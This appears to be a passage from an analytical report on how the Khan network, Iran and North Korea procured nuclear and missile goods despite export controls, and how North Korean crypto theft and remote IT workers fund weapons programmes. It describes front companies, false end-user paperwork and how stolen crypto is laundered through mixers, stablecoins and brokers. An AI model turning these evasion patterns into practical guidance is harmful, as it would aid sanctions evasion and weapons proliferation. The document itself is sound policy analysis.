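Khan worked from 1972 to 1975 for an Amsterdam engineering firm that was a subcontractor of Urenco, the enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up. He translated technical documents, spent 16 days at Urenco's plant in Almelo, and went home with centrifuge designs and a good knowledge of which European firms made the parts. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeal court threw out the conviction because he had never properly received the summons.

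In Pakistan he ran an enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad, whose first centrifuges copied Urenco's. The P-1, which Iran calls the IR-1, came from a Dutch design and had an aluminium rotor. The P-2 came from a German design and could spin faster because its rotor was made of maraging steel, an exceptionally strong alloy.

For about ten years, Khan's European contacts supplied Pakistan. From 1987 some of them also sold to other countries, and by the late 1990s the network had its own workshops. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, handled orders and money. The Tinners, a family of Swiss engineers, supplied vacuum equipment and expertise. A South African workshop built the pipework that feeds gas into the centrifuges and draws it off, and Turkish firms supplied motors and electrical equipment.

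A Malaysian factory, Scomi Precision Engineering, made centrifuge parts under a contract worth about $3.4 million, with Urs Tinner supervising. It sent four consignments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. The company said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and the Malaysian police accepted this. The company's claim is plausible because no single workshop in the network made anything that looked like a whole centrifuge.

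The network had three known customers. Most details about North Korea come from Salisbury's *Shopping For Mass Destruction* (2024), a study for the British research institute RUSI. Those about Iran and Libya come mostly from what the two governments told the IAEA and from Tahir's statements to the Malaysian police.

| Customer | Main deliveries | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | P-1 drawings and sample parts in 1987, then parts for about 500 P-1s and drawings of the P-2 in the mid-1990s | About $3 million for the second round, according to Tahir |
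| North Korea | Design information in the 1990s, then about two dozen P-1s and P-2s around 2000, with measuring equipment and access to Khan's workshops | Disputed (missiles, or cash) |
| Libya | From 1997, 20 complete P-1s and parts for 200 more, two P-2s and an order for 10,000, nearly two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, and papers on a warhead design | Roughly $100 million, by most estimates |

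Libya bought far more than Iran and used almost none of it. Iran got poor value at first. It told the IAEA that some parts were so bad that the network had to send replacements in 1997. Some were also second-hand. In 2003 inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium on Iranian equipment, which Iran said had arrived on imported parts. Pakistan gave the agency some old components for comparison in 2005, and the results largely supported Iran's explanation.

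Pakistan's government has always said that Khan acted alone, but this is hard to believe in full, since the army guarded his laboratory and the machines for North Korea left by air. Khan said in 2008 that the army had supervised that shipment, although by then he had a grievance against the generals and wanted to clear his name. Some senior officers are more likely to have known about the North Korean deal than about the Libyan one, in which the network was selling mostly for money.

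American and British intelligence had been watching the network since about 2000 and had recruited members of the Tinner family. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers of Malaysian centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya had been in secret talks with London and Washington since March. On 19 December it announced that it was giving up its weapons programmes, then handed over its equipment and named its suppliers. Iran had also begun to give the IAEA names. On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television. President Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept him under house arrest until 2009 and never let foreign investigators question him before he died in 2021.

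The exposure came too late to matter much to Iran or North Korea, which already had the designs. Few of the network's members spent long in prison. Investigators found electronic drawings on the Tinners' computers, including designs for a warhead more compact than the one Libya had received. The Swiss government destroyed those files, but nobody knows how many other copies exist.

### From order to delivery

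A centrifuge drawing is only useful to a state that can get the steel, pumps, valves and gauges to build the machine. Most of these are dual-use goods, and illicit orders for them usually go through the same stages. The weapons programme identifies something it cannot make and passes the order to a middleman abroad, who invents a customer with an innocent use for the goods. Someone pays through a bank, and the goods travel through a third country. *Illicit Trade Networks* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2020) identifies points all along this route where a company or government can intervene, and there are known failures at each stage.

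The equipment a state tries to buy can be enough to reveal its nuclear programme. In the early 1980s, soon after American intelligence spotted a new reactor at Yongbyon, a North Korean organisation asked West German companies for 50 remote manipulators, shielding walls, glove boxes and other equipment for handling radioactive material. According to Salisbury, a West German government paper of November 1984 said the last items on the list pointed to a reprocessing plant. The United States and Britain began asking their partners to block such sales, but North Korea still finished the plant.

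Middlemen are easier to identify than to stop. From 1986 a North Korean diplomat, Yun Ho-Jin, was posted to the IAEA in Vienna, the agency that was supposed to inspect his country. He used the posting to build business contacts in Europe. When North Korea left the agency in 1994, he took his contacts to Beijing and founded a company called Namchongang. The UN did not sanction it until 2009. Hong Kong acted more quickly in 1993, when officials raided a firm that had appeared in numerous intelligence reports. The firm admitted the next year to exporting thousands of electronic components to North Korea.

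An alert supplier can often detect a customer's false story. *The Exploitation of the Global Financial Systems for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Kassenova, 2020) describes an Iranian company that ordered equipment from Norway in 2006, supposedly for a biology laboratory. The supplier noticed that the equipment was better than a civilian laboratory needed and did not suit the layout of the room. Few suppliers look that closely, and small firms often lack the resources to.

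The authorities' controls are weakest at the payment stage. A bank sees a sum and a name, and perhaps a vague description of the goods. In one case Kassenova cites, the payment for American chemical equipment sent to Syria was marked "laboratory spare parts". Banks check names against lists of sanctioned people and firms, but up to 85% of the matches are false alarms, and new front companies are not on the lists. Because banks will never have the expertise to judge the goods, Kassenova advises them to study their customers and patterns of payment.

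Customs officers and navies can still stop goods on the way. In April 2003 a German businessman shipped 22 tonnes of aluminium tubes from Hamburg, naming a Chinese aircraft company as the customer, although German officials had already told him he could not export them. The officials alerted the shipping line, which had the tubes unloaded in Egypt. The tubes suited the outer casing of a centrifuge, and Yun's name came up in the inquiry. Salisbury notes that Yun was implicated in one failed attempt, and possibly one successful attempt, to buy tubes for several thousand centrifuges.

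Whether a shipment is caught depends heavily on which countries it passes through. Albright and colleagues scored the trade controls of 200 countries and territories in 2019–2020. Only 29 earned at least two-thirds of the available points, and about 120 had no general export controls.

### The gauges at Natanz

The best-documented Iranian purchase is a set of American pressure gauges. Gas inside a centrifuge plant has to stay at very low pressure, which operators measure with precise gauges called pressure transducers. Microchip factories use them too, so they have a large legitimate market.

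Sihai Cheng, a Chinese trader, began selling parts to an Iranian buyer, Seyed Abolfazl Shahab Jamili, in 2005. The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran* reconstructs their business from the indictment and other court papers. At first Cheng supplied thousands of Chinese-made valves, switches and steel bellows. In 2007 Jamili told him by email that the parts were for a "very big" and "secret" project. In February 2009 Jamili asked for better gauges, either British ones or a particular model made by MKS Instruments of Massachusetts.

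MKS needed an American export licence to send the gauges to China, and no licence would have allowed a sale to Iran. Employees at the company's Shanghai subsidiary helped Cheng. One set up two shell companies to pose as customers, and others put the names of real Chinese firms on the orders. MKS headquarters passed this information to the US Department of Commerce in good faith and received its licences. Cheng then bought the gauges in Shanghai and sent them to Tehran.

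Between April 2009 and January 2011 Cheng ordered more than 1,000 gauges worth over $1.8 million, or roughly $1,500 each. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years for Providing U.S. Goods* puts the total at 1,185, the figure used at sentencing, while U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's *Chinese national sentenced to 9 years for providing US goods* puts it at nearly 2,000. When he pleaded guilty, Cheng admitted to only the 185 he had shipped in 2009, according to the Department of Justice. The 1,185 figure is probably the best, since it rests on expert evidence that the defence could challenge in court.

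The gauges went to Kalaye Electric, the company behind Iran's secret early centrifuge tests. Iran Times' *Chinese man charged with supplying Iran transducers* (2014) reports that prosecutors also produced a photograph of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad at Natanz, which they said showed two of the gauges Cheng had sold. This is doubtful, because the well-known photographs of Ahmadinejad among the centrifuges date from April 2008, a year before Cheng's first MKS order. If the picture is one of those, another supplier had already got MKS gauges into Natanz.

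When the Justice Department announced the sentence, it did not explain how investigators had found the scheme. The investigation may well have started with MKS's Shanghai office. In May 2012 American agents arrested the office's sales manager, Qiang Hu, in Massachusetts. He later admitted using false customers to deliver more than $6.5 million worth of gauges to unauthorised buyers in China. A grand jury charged Cheng and Jamili in November 2013. British police arrested Cheng in February 2014, and Britain extradited him that December.

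Cheng pleaded guilty in December 2015, and on 27 January 2016 Judge Patti Saris sentenced him to nine years in prison, finding that he "knowingly provided material support to develop a nuclear weapon". The sentence was much longer than the sentencing guidelines suggested, and ICE called it the longest American sentence for export violations. An appeal court upheld it in March 2017, the National Law Review reported. Jamili never stood trial. The United States dropped the charges against him in a prisoner exchange with Iran ten days before Cheng's sentencing, according to Export Practitioner's *Chinese National Sent to Prison for Iran Exports* (2016).

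The licence requirement forced Cheng to corrupt employees of the manufacturer, and their paperwork later helped to convict him. But the case also shows the main limit of export controls, because the gauges had been in Iran for more than a year by the time of the first arrest.

### North Korea's buyers in China and Russia

Cheng was a private trader who worked for profit, but North Korea relies more on its own officials. Salisbury drew on UN expert reports, American sanctions notices, British archives and interviews to describe North Korea's buyers since 2017. He thinks a few dozen North Korean agents, or perhaps more than 100, are working abroad at any one time. They belong to trading companies, embassies, intelligence services and research institutes, and most of them work in China and Russia, where they run little risk of arrest.

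Some of the buyers have technical training. Choe Chol Min, who represented a North Korean defence academy in Beijing, seems to have published papers on materials and metal casting before he became a buyer. His wife, Choe Un Jong, a diplomat at the North Korean embassy there, helped order bearings for missiles. The United States sanctioned both in 2023. O Yong Ho, a commercial counsellor at the embassy in Moscow, tried to buy 3,000 tons of submarine steel worth more than $10 million, and obtained computer drawings of a Soviet cruise missile from a Russian rocket scientist.

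Chinese traders handle most of the trade between China and North Korea. In a 2010 slide presentation, one company in the border city of Dandong claimed to account for a fifth of it. Another imported nearly $700 million of North Korean coal between 2013 and 2017, according to a confidential source cited in an American court complaint. Traders like these spent the proceeds on dual-use goods as well as sugar, fertiliser and phones, and the ordinary purchases hid the sensitive ones.

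Salisbury acknowledges that he has little evidence on nuclear purchases. There have been few seizures of nuclear goods, and many accounts of particular agents come from a single unnamed government or from American officials. His description of how the buyers operate is well supported, but it doesn't show how many purchases succeed.

### Did sanctions improve the buyers?

In the 2016 study *Stopping North Korea, Inc*, John Park and Jim Walsh concluded that sanctions had, in some ways, made North Korea better at buying. They interviewed North Koreans who had managed state trading companies before defecting. As sanctions made the business riskier, the companies had to pay Chinese middlemen higher commissions, which attracted more capable ones who knew how to arrange finance and transport and had good relations with private Chinese firms. North Korean managers also moved to Chinese cities, where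 they could work alongside their suppliers.

This explanation is convincing because it relies on ordinary commercial behaviour: better people took the work when the pay went up. But the evidence is limited, because the former managers had left before the much harsher sanctions of 2016 and 2017 and mostly knew about general trade. It is also hard to say how well the system would have worked without sanctions, when North Korea could have ordered what it wanted directly from the manufacturers.

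C4ADS (2017), a Washington research group that traces illicit networks through trade and company records, was more optimistic about sanctions. It found that only 5,233 Chinese companies had traded with North Korea between 2013 and 2016, and it described the overseas system as "centralized, limited, and vulnerable". Both accounts can be right, because a small group of skilled middlemen is efficient but exposed if the host government decides to act. China has seldom wanted to act, but the RAND study *North Korea's Black Knights and Dark Networks* (Mallory, Geneson and colleagues, 2025) still recommended pressing Beijing to take a stricter line on evasion inside its borders.

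Controls made buying more expensive. The commissions that Park and Walsh described added to the price, and prosecutors said Cheng had used the threat of war between Iran and the United States to increase his profits. But the sums were small for a government. All of Cheng's MKS gauges cost less than $2 million, and Kassenova notes that payments for weapons goods are not usually strikingly large. Higher prices alone were unlikely to stop either state.

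Lower quality probably hurt them more. Buyers who can't get controlled goods often settle for slightly worse ones just below the legal limits, and these are more likely to fail in a weapons programme. Press reports suggest that some of the apparently European and Japanese electronics in North Korean missiles fired at Ukraine were counterfeit. Jamili's request for American gauges in 2009 implies that Iran was dissatisfied with what it already had.

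Controls also caused delays, but it is hard to say how long they were. Iran had drawings of the P-2 by the mid-1990s. In 2004 it told the IAEA that its contractor could not make the maraging steel rotors and had switched to carbon fibre. It did not install its carbon-fibre IR-2m in large numbers until 2013. Controls on maraging steel and carbon fibre must explain some of that delay, but Iran also said that it did no work on the P-2 until 2002, which the IAEA found hard to believe. In 2012 the UN's expert panel reported that sanctions were slowing Iran's purchases of some critical items. The loss of the aluminium tubes in 2003 and Japan's efforts to stop exports of frequency converters, which control centrifuge speed, probably delayed North Korea's enrichment too. Outsiders cannot tell by how much because they do not know when North Korea first enriched uranium.

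Albright and colleagues claim only that export controls slow and complicate nuclear programmes and give diplomacy more time, which seems about right. The 2015 nuclear deal is an example of diplomats using that time. R. Scott Kemp, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a serious case in 2014 that the delay is never very long, because a state with modest engineering skills can build simple centrifuges from goods that no government controls. On his view, export controls mostly affect states that choose to copy a difficult foreign design. But Iran and North Korea both chose to buy Khan's machines, which suggests that their engineers did not find the simple route easy.

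### What they still had to buy

Decades of practice have reduced what North Korea needs from abroad. Salisbury's interviewees thought it could now make most of the nuclear-specific goods it requires, and probably most missile-specific ones. It is believed to build its own centrifuges, with imported machine tools. In 2011 it bought six heavy Chinese trucks, supposedly for the timber industry, and used them to carry missiles. In 2020 one government told the UN experts that North Korea was still struggling to build the largest missile vehicles. By 2024 the experts were reporting that it had become more self-sufficient in vehicles, missile bodies and motor casings.

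Materials have been harder to replace than machinery. The same 2024 report listed 60 critical items for ballistic missiles, 23 of which North Korea had tried to buy abroad between 2018 and 2023. The country still needed imported speciality steel, aluminium alloys and high-grade carbon fibre, and it had trouble making the chemicals for solid fuel pure enough. One buyer ordered more than 80 tonnes of a single missile-grade stainless steel in early 2021, while North Korea's borders were closed because of Covid-19. UN experts estimate that the programme needs about ten tonnes of aluminium powder a year for solid fuel. A buyer in the Chinese city of Shenyang shipped several tonnes of it.

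Electronics are the clearest example of North Korea's continuing dependence on foreign goods. Conflict Armament Research found 290 foreign components in the wreckage of one North Korean missile in Ukraine. They came from 26 companies in eight countries and territories, and more than three-quarters originated in the United States. Most of those that the investigators could date were less than three years old, so North Korea was buying chips and fitting them into missiles within a couple of years. But one of Salisbury's experts thought that North Korea could manage without Western goods if it had to, because China now makes most dual-use items.

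The market for pressure gauges supports this expert's view. In 2009 an Iranian buyer went to great trouble to get American gauges through Shanghai. In 2013 and 2016 a North Korean agent bought gauges from a Chinese company, although it is not clear who had made them. Albright and colleagues also describe such states' attempts to copy the gauges, and note that a state that learns to copy a controlled product often still has to import some parts, which are usually less sensitive and easier to buy.

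Iran has similar needs. It announced in 2011 that it had started producing carbon fibre, but it has kept looking abroad for the stronger grades that the best rotors require. It may also have to buy replacements for some of the equipment it lost when its centrifuge workshops were bombed.

North Korea may need its smugglers less if Russia will sell to it openly. Salisbury considered Russia's willingness to sell the most important influence on North Korea's future purchasing, though he thought Russia might stop short of direct help with nuclear weapons and missiles. A later RUSI paper, *Evaluating Russian support for North Korea’s nuclear weapons* (Crawford, Saiz Erausquin and Pawlus, 2026), examines how Russian technical and financial support might already be advancing the nuclear programme.

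## How does cyber theft pay for weapons, and what technology does it bring?

North Korea has stolen more cryptocurrency than any other government, and one large theft brings in far more than its weapons buyers are known to have spent. It also steals weapons designs, but there is much less evidence that it has used them in weapons. Iran's hackers mostly spy and sabotage, and Iran gets its money from oil.

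### Training a hacking force

North Korea looks for future hackers in its schools. According to defectors, children who excel at mathematics go to special classes, and the best go on to elite universities. Cyberwarfare courses last three to five years, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026). In its 2022 defence white paper, South Korea estimated that the North had about 6,800 people working on cyber operations.

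The fullest public account of how they work is the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) called it one of the most comprehensive overviews of the subject, although many of its findings cite only an unnamed member government. Most of the hacking expertise belongs to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency, which recruits talented and often well-connected graduates of Moranbong University. Three of its units do most of the known work:

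- The 110 Research Institute probably has the most hackers, and much of their work is stealing money. They include TraderTraitor, the group behind the largest thefts.
- The 63 Research Center spies on officials, journalists and foreign policy researchers, mainly in South Korea and the United States.
- Office 970 steals military and nuclear information. It pays some of its own expenses with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

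Some hackers live abroad, mostly in China, and work under the names of front companies. More can now work from North Korea, because Chinese and Russian telecommunications firms have helped improve the country's internet connections.

The early attacks were mainly political. In 2014 North Korean hackers broke into Sony Pictures, which was about to release a comedy about killing Kim Jong Un, and published its confidential files. They then turned to banks, and in 2016 they sent false orders to transfer nearly $1 billion from the New York account of Bangladesh's central bank and got away with $81 million. Around the same time, the bureau set up a team to steal cryptocurrency. The timing made sense because the UN was cutting off most of the country's legal trade, and the new cryptocurrency exchanges held a lot of money behind weak security.

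### How much have they stolen?

Cryptocurrency transactions appear on public ledgers, so private firms can add up thefts and trace the coins. Finance.ua's *Хакери з КНДР викрали криптовалюту на $7,4 млрд у 2026 році* collects estimates by one such firm, Chainalysis. The table combines these with the MSMT figure for 2024 and a TRM Labs figure for 2026.

| Year | Estimated theft | Largest known victim |
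|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $29 million | Several small exchanges |
| 2018 | $522 million | Several exchanges |
| 2022 | $1.65 billion | Ronin, the network of an online game (over $600 million) |
| 2023 | $660 million | Atomic Wallet and other smaller services |
| 2024 | $1.19 to $1.3 billion | DMM Bitcoin, Japan ($308 million) |
| 2025 | Just over $2 billion | Bybit, Dubai ($1.46 billion) |
| 2026, to 30 October | $7.4 billion | Binance ($6.36 billion) |

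The lower figure for 2024 includes only the thefts that the MSMT governments could attribute to North Korea with high certainty. Those governments had counted $1.65 billion for 2025 by the end of September, and the US State Department later added $400 million, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* gives a total since 2017, of which about $5.4 billion was stolen before 2026. Chainalysis's figures for 2022 to 2025 alone add up to more than that, so the two firms disagree about which thefts to attribute to North Korea.

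The total stolen each year depends on one or two big thefts. In the first half of 2026, North Korean hackers took $643 million, according to the TRM Labs figures in RYT9's *แฮกเกอร์เกาหลีเหนือโกยเงิน 643 ล้านดอลลาร์จากการขโมยคริปโทฯ ครึ่งปีแรก*. Euronews' *North Korean hackers suspected in €332.8m crypto heist* (2026) reported another suspected theft in September. Then hackers took $6.36 billion from Binance wallets, most of it in about 20 minutes. Without the Binance theft, the 2026 total would be about $1 billion, half of the previous year's.

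The FBI attributed both the Bybit and the Binance thefts to TraderTraitor. According to the MSMT account, the group tricked a developer at the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software, probably with a fake job test, and so never had to break into the exchange itself. It then altered what Bybit's staff saw on their screens, so that they handed over control of a wallet while thinking they were approving a routine transfer. The Binance theft began with an engineer's compromised laptop, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills*. TraderTraitor may have only a dozen or so members. Kim Yo Jong, Kim Jong Un's sister, dismissed the American accusation over Binance as absurd, according to iProUP's *Hackeo a Binance y otros ataques explican el récord de robos cripto*.

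### Turning coins into cash

Stolen coins are of limited use until someone exchanges them for ordinary money. The hackers swap them for other kinds of cryptocurrency, often several times, and use services that mix many people's coins to hide the trail. They usually end up with stablecoins, which an issuer keeps at one dollar each. Brokers, mostly in China, take these and pay out Chinese currency, minus a commission. North Koreans and their helpers have used at least 15 Chinese banks. MSMT governments have been giving Beijing the names and account details of brokers since 2023, but China has not told them of any action it has taken. The hackers have recently begun using brokers in Russia too.

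This system can handle very large sums. By September 2025, seven months after the Bybit theft, the hackers had probably converted all the money. The MSMT report states this as fact in one passage and as likely in another.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of stolen money that North Korea usually loses to commissions, falling prices and seizures. Outsiders can sometimes freeze much of it. According to TRM Labs, stablecoin issuers and the administrators of one network froze nearly $2.7 billion after the Binance theft, about 42% of the total. Other reports put the frozen amount as high as $3 billion. The thieves still held $2.4 billion in coins that no issuer can freeze, and had presumably already moved the remaining $1.3 billion or so. Binance said it had replaced about 95% of what it lost, but it used its own money and reserve funds, so this took nothing from the thieves.

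Less experienced thieves can fail at this stage. In March 2024 a North Korean developer working on Munchables, an online game, stole coins worth $62.5 million. The network he used limited how quickly he could move them, and he cashed out only $6,220. The next day the thieves gave the rest back.

### Remote IT workers

The Munchables thief was one of the North Koreans who take remote jobs in information technology (IT) under false identities. The UN required its members to send home all North Koreans earning income abroad by December 2019, but many IT workers stayed or have been replaced by others. In early 2025 the MSMT governments estimated that there were between 1,000 and 2,000 IT workers abroad:

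- 1,000 to 1,500 in China
- 150 to 300 in Russia
- 20 to 40 in Laos
- a handful each in Nigeria, Tanzania, Guinea and Equatorial Guinea, and an unknown number in Cambodia

Another 450 to 1,200 worked from North Korea. A UN estimate in 2023 was much higher, at 3,000 to 10,000 overseas.

The workers pretend to be from other countries, including Ukraine and the United States, and pay local helpers to receive company laptops and wages for them. Each has to bring in at least $10,000 a month but may keep as little as 5 to 10% of it. The MSMT governments estimated the workers' total earnings in 2024 at $350 million to $800 million. The top of that range is hard to believe because 3,200 workers, the highest number these governments give, would earn $384 million a year at $10,000 a month each. A total of $800 million would require many more workers or average earnings well above the quota.

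Christina Chapman, an American who kept a house full of such laptops in Arizona, helped North Koreans get work at more than 300 US companies between 2020 and 2023. The employers included an aerospace manufacturer, a car maker and a Silicon Valley technology company. The scheme brought in more than $17 million, and in 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Other workers got into defence subcontractors in Europe and a hospital network in China.

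Most of these IT workers seem to have wanted the salary. MSMT attributes to them only about $23 million of the thefts it lists for 2024, roughly 2% of the year's total, although its list leaves out the Munchables coins, which the thieves returned. Their access is still dangerous. Since late 2024 more of them have threatened to publish employers' data after being fired, and at least one team installed malicious software on its leader's orders. Workers at another company, Ryugyong, had diagrams of missile guidance circuits and were trying to buy drone parts. An IT worker can therefore also be a spy or a weapons buyer, although there is no way to tell how many are.

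### Does hacking pay for half of everything?

Articles about North Korean hackers often say that hacking earns about half of the country's foreign currency and pays for 40% of its weapons programmes. Both figures come from the UN expert panel's March 2024 report, which attributed each to a different unnamed government and published no calculation for either. Anne Neuberger, then a White House security official, said in 2022 that cyber theft provided up to a third of the missile programme's money, and in 2023 that it provided about half. The Straits Times wrote that TraderTraitor's revenue "could be funding nearly half" of the banned weapons programmes, without giving a calculation.

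The claim about foreign currency is fairly well supported. The MSMT governments estimated that cryptocurrency theft brought in about one-third of North Korea's foreign currency in 2024. The thefts came to $1.19 billion, so the total must have been about $3.6 billion. Adding the IT workers' earnings raises the share to between 43% and 56%. But these figures count the coins at their value when stolen, before laundering losses, and the same governments may have supplied both the one-third estimate and the panel's. The share also changes a lot from year to year. It fell in 2024, although thefts rose by half, because Russia was buying so many weapons.

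The 40% claim is much weaker. Calculating it requires knowing what the weapons programmes cost, which North Korea does not publish. Much of that cost is wages, electricity and domestic materials, which the state does not pay for in dollars. Money is also interchangeable, so stolen dollars spent on fuel free up other dollars for missile parts. The agencies that run the IT workers use some of the earnings for weapons, but they also spend on construction and consumer goods.

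The thefts are better compared with the cost of what the weapons programmes must import. The known purchases were cheap for a government, and North Korea stole more than $1 billion in 2024 alone, which would probably have paid for all of them many times over. Its weapons buyers now probably have more trouble finding a seller and getting the goods home than finding the money.

### Earnings from Russia

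Arms sales to Russia are the other large source of income. The Korea Times cites an unattributed estimate that North Korea has earned $22 billion in foreign income since 2022 by supporting Russia's war. The cryptocurrency it stole over the same period comes to about $13 billion, before subtracting funds that others froze. By these figures, Russia has been the larger source, although The Straits Times describes cryptocurrency as dwarfing even the relationship with Russia.

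The $22 billion figure is hard to reconcile with the MSMT estimate. If North Korea earned about $3.6 billion in foreign currency from all sources in 2024, Russia cannot have paid it much more than $2 billion in cash that year. The larger figure may include goods Russia supplied instead of money, such as oil and air defences. Olena Guseinova, a researcher in Seoul, estimated in October 2024 that North Korea had sold Russia arms worth between $1.7 billion and $5.5 billion.

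The estimates vary so much because outsiders don't know the prices. North Korea has supplied about nine million shells and rockets, according to the first MSMT report as summarised in Euromaidan Press' *North Korea’s troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*. Each $100 added to the assumed average price raises the value of the shipments by $900 million. Russia has probably been worth billions of dollars to North Korea, but a more exact figure would be a guess.

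### Have stolen designs reached a weapon?

North Korean hackers have broken into many defence companies. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Rim Jong Hyok of the Reconnaissance General Bureau over a scheme that extorted money from hospitals and used it to pay for the servers behind other attacks. The targets of those attacks included NASA, the US Air Force, an American satellite builder, a Taiwanese defence company and two South Korean ones. In May 2024 Office 970's hackers broke into the update server of a security program used by South Korean defence firms and took large amounts of data, including weapons designs. North Korea also steals from friendly countries, and in December 2024 TraderTraitor broke into the Chinese drone manufacturer DJI to get drone research.

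North Korean hackers have also attacked nuclear organisations. In 2014 hackers published manuals and partial plans of South Korean power reactors, and prosecutors in Seoul blamed North Korea. In 2021 a North Korean group broke into the network of South Korea's atomic energy research institute. Power reactor plans are little help in making a bomb, and North Korea had already run its own plutonium reactor for decades.

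The MSMT report makes the strongest claims that stolen designs were put to use. It says North Korea adopted stolen South Korean and British technology for missiles, air defence and uranium processing, and put stolen South Korean optical equipment on a satellite launched in 2023. It also says that South Korean technology for pushing a missile out of its tube before the engine fires shortened the development of submarine missiles. For most of these claims the report cites South Korean news stories, some of which quote the country's intelligence service. None of the governments has published a comparison of the stolen files with the North Korean parts.

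The dates raise doubts about the submarine claim. The best-known theft of South Korean submarine data, from the shipbuilder Daewoo, happened in April 2016. North Korea had already shown a missile being ejected under water in 2015, so that theft could have helped only with later missiles. The satellite claim is easier to believe, because South Korea recovered wreckage from a failed launch in May 2023 and could examine it. But South Korea's military concluded that the satellite had no military use for reconnaissance.

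The potentially most valuable theft was in Russia. Reuters reported in 2023 that two North Korean groups had been inside the network of NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a Russian missile designer, for at least five months from late 2021. Nobody has established what they took. Markus Schiller, the rocket engineer who doubted that North Korea could have developed its missiles alone, told Reuters that plans would not help much, because building a missile takes far more than drawings. North Korea's trouble with the Musudan supports his view, since that missile had a proven Soviet design. Stolen data is probably most useful to engineers who can already build something similar and want to see how someone else solved a problem. It could therefore have shortened some of North Korea's recent work, but there is no public proof that it has.

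### How Iran differs

Iran has had much less need to steal money because it exports oil. The US Energy Information Administration estimated its oil export revenue at about $53 billion in 2023, roughly four times what North Korea has stolen in cryptocurrency since 2017. Some Iranian hackers have extorted ransoms, but for much smaller sums. Iran has also been a victim of hacking. In June 2025 a group that many researchers link to Israel destroyed about $90 million in coins belonging to Nobitex, Iran's largest exchange.

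Iranian groups do steal technology. In 2020 American prosecutors charged three Iranians, one of them a member of the IRGC, with hacking aerospace and satellite companies. In an earlier case, from 2012, hackers took a program for designing ammunition and other projectiles from Arrow Tech, a small company in Vermont. Prosecutors said the Iranians behind the theft marketed it to universities and to military and government bodies in Iran. One of the hackers, Nima Golestaneh, pleaded guilty in 2015 and was freed in the prisoner exchange that also ended the case against the gauge buyer Jamili. The software could have saved Iranian engineers some work, but the prosecutors did not link it to any particular weapon.

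The clearest example of a foreign design in an Iranian weapon came from an American RQ-170 stealth drone that Iran captured in 2011. Iran later built drones of the same shape. Israel shot one down in Israeli airspace in February 2018, and Israeli officials said it was a copy. Iranian engineers could measure and take apart the aircraft itself, which is a great advantage over having only files.

The American blockade has given Iran a stronger reason to steal money. At September's rate of about 260,000 barrels a day, its oil exports would bring in less than $10 billion a year even at $100 a barrel. But Iran had not begun stealing on North Korea's scale by the end of October. TRM Labs attributed 85% of the value of all cryptocurrency hacks in 2026 to North Korea, which leaves about $1.3 billion for all other hackers combined.

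## Why did they get further than Iraq, Libya and Syria?

All five countries had foreign help, but North Korea built a bomb, Iran came close to one, and Iraq, Libya and Syria failed. North Korea kept working for decades, learned to run its own reactor and plants, and bordered a great power that did not want it to collapse. Iran had the engineers but several times chose to stop or slow down. Iraq, Libya and Syria relied on imported technology, and their enemies attacked or frightened them before they could master it.

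| | North Korea | Iran | Iraq | Libya | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main years** | About 1980 to now | 1985 to now, with weapon design halted in 2003 | Mid-1970s to 1991 | 1970s to 2003, on and off | About 2001 to 2007 |
| **Foreign supply** | Soviet training and a small reactor, later Khan's centrifuges | Khan's centrifuges, Chinese uranium and plant designs | French reactor, Italian laboratories, German centrifuge advice | Soviet research reactor, then most of what Khan sold | Reactor built with North Korean help |
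| **Money** | Poor, but spends heavily on its forces | Oil income, reduced by sanctions | Oil income, billions of dollars spent | Oil income, roughly $100 million to Khan | Small economy, cost unknown |
| **Home expertise** | Decades of reactor work | Many engineers | Able physicists, weak industry | Very little | Very little |
| **Outside protection** | Soviet Union, then China | Russian and Chinese diplomatic support | None that prevented attack | None | None that prevented attack |
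| **Outcome** | Six tests, perhaps 50 or 60 warheads | Uranium at 60%, no known bomb | About a kilogram of slightly enriched uranium | No enriched uranium of its own | Israel destroyed the reactor |

### How the other three failed

Iraq bought a French research reactor, Osirak, in the mid-1970s, along with Italian laboratories that could separate small amounts of plutonium. Israel bombed the reactor in June 1981, before it started operating. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who interviewed Iraqi scientists, argues that Osirak was badly suited to making bomb material and that the attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to begin a secret weapons programme in earnest. Saddam released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had detained for defending an arrested colleague, to lead the programme.

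Jafar's main hope was electromagnetic separation, an American method from the 1940s. Powerful magnets bend a beam of uranium atoms, and the heavier atoms swing slightly wider. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) reports that Iraq also tried centrifuges, lasers and two chemical methods. By 1991 these methods had produced about a kilogram of uranium, most of it only slightly enriched. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash project to take highly enriched uranium out of its French and Soviet reactor fuel, which IAEA inspectors checked only every six months. American bombing in January 1991 stopped the work, and inspectors then found the plants and destroyed what remained. The United States invaded in 2003 to remove a supposedly revived programme, but found none.

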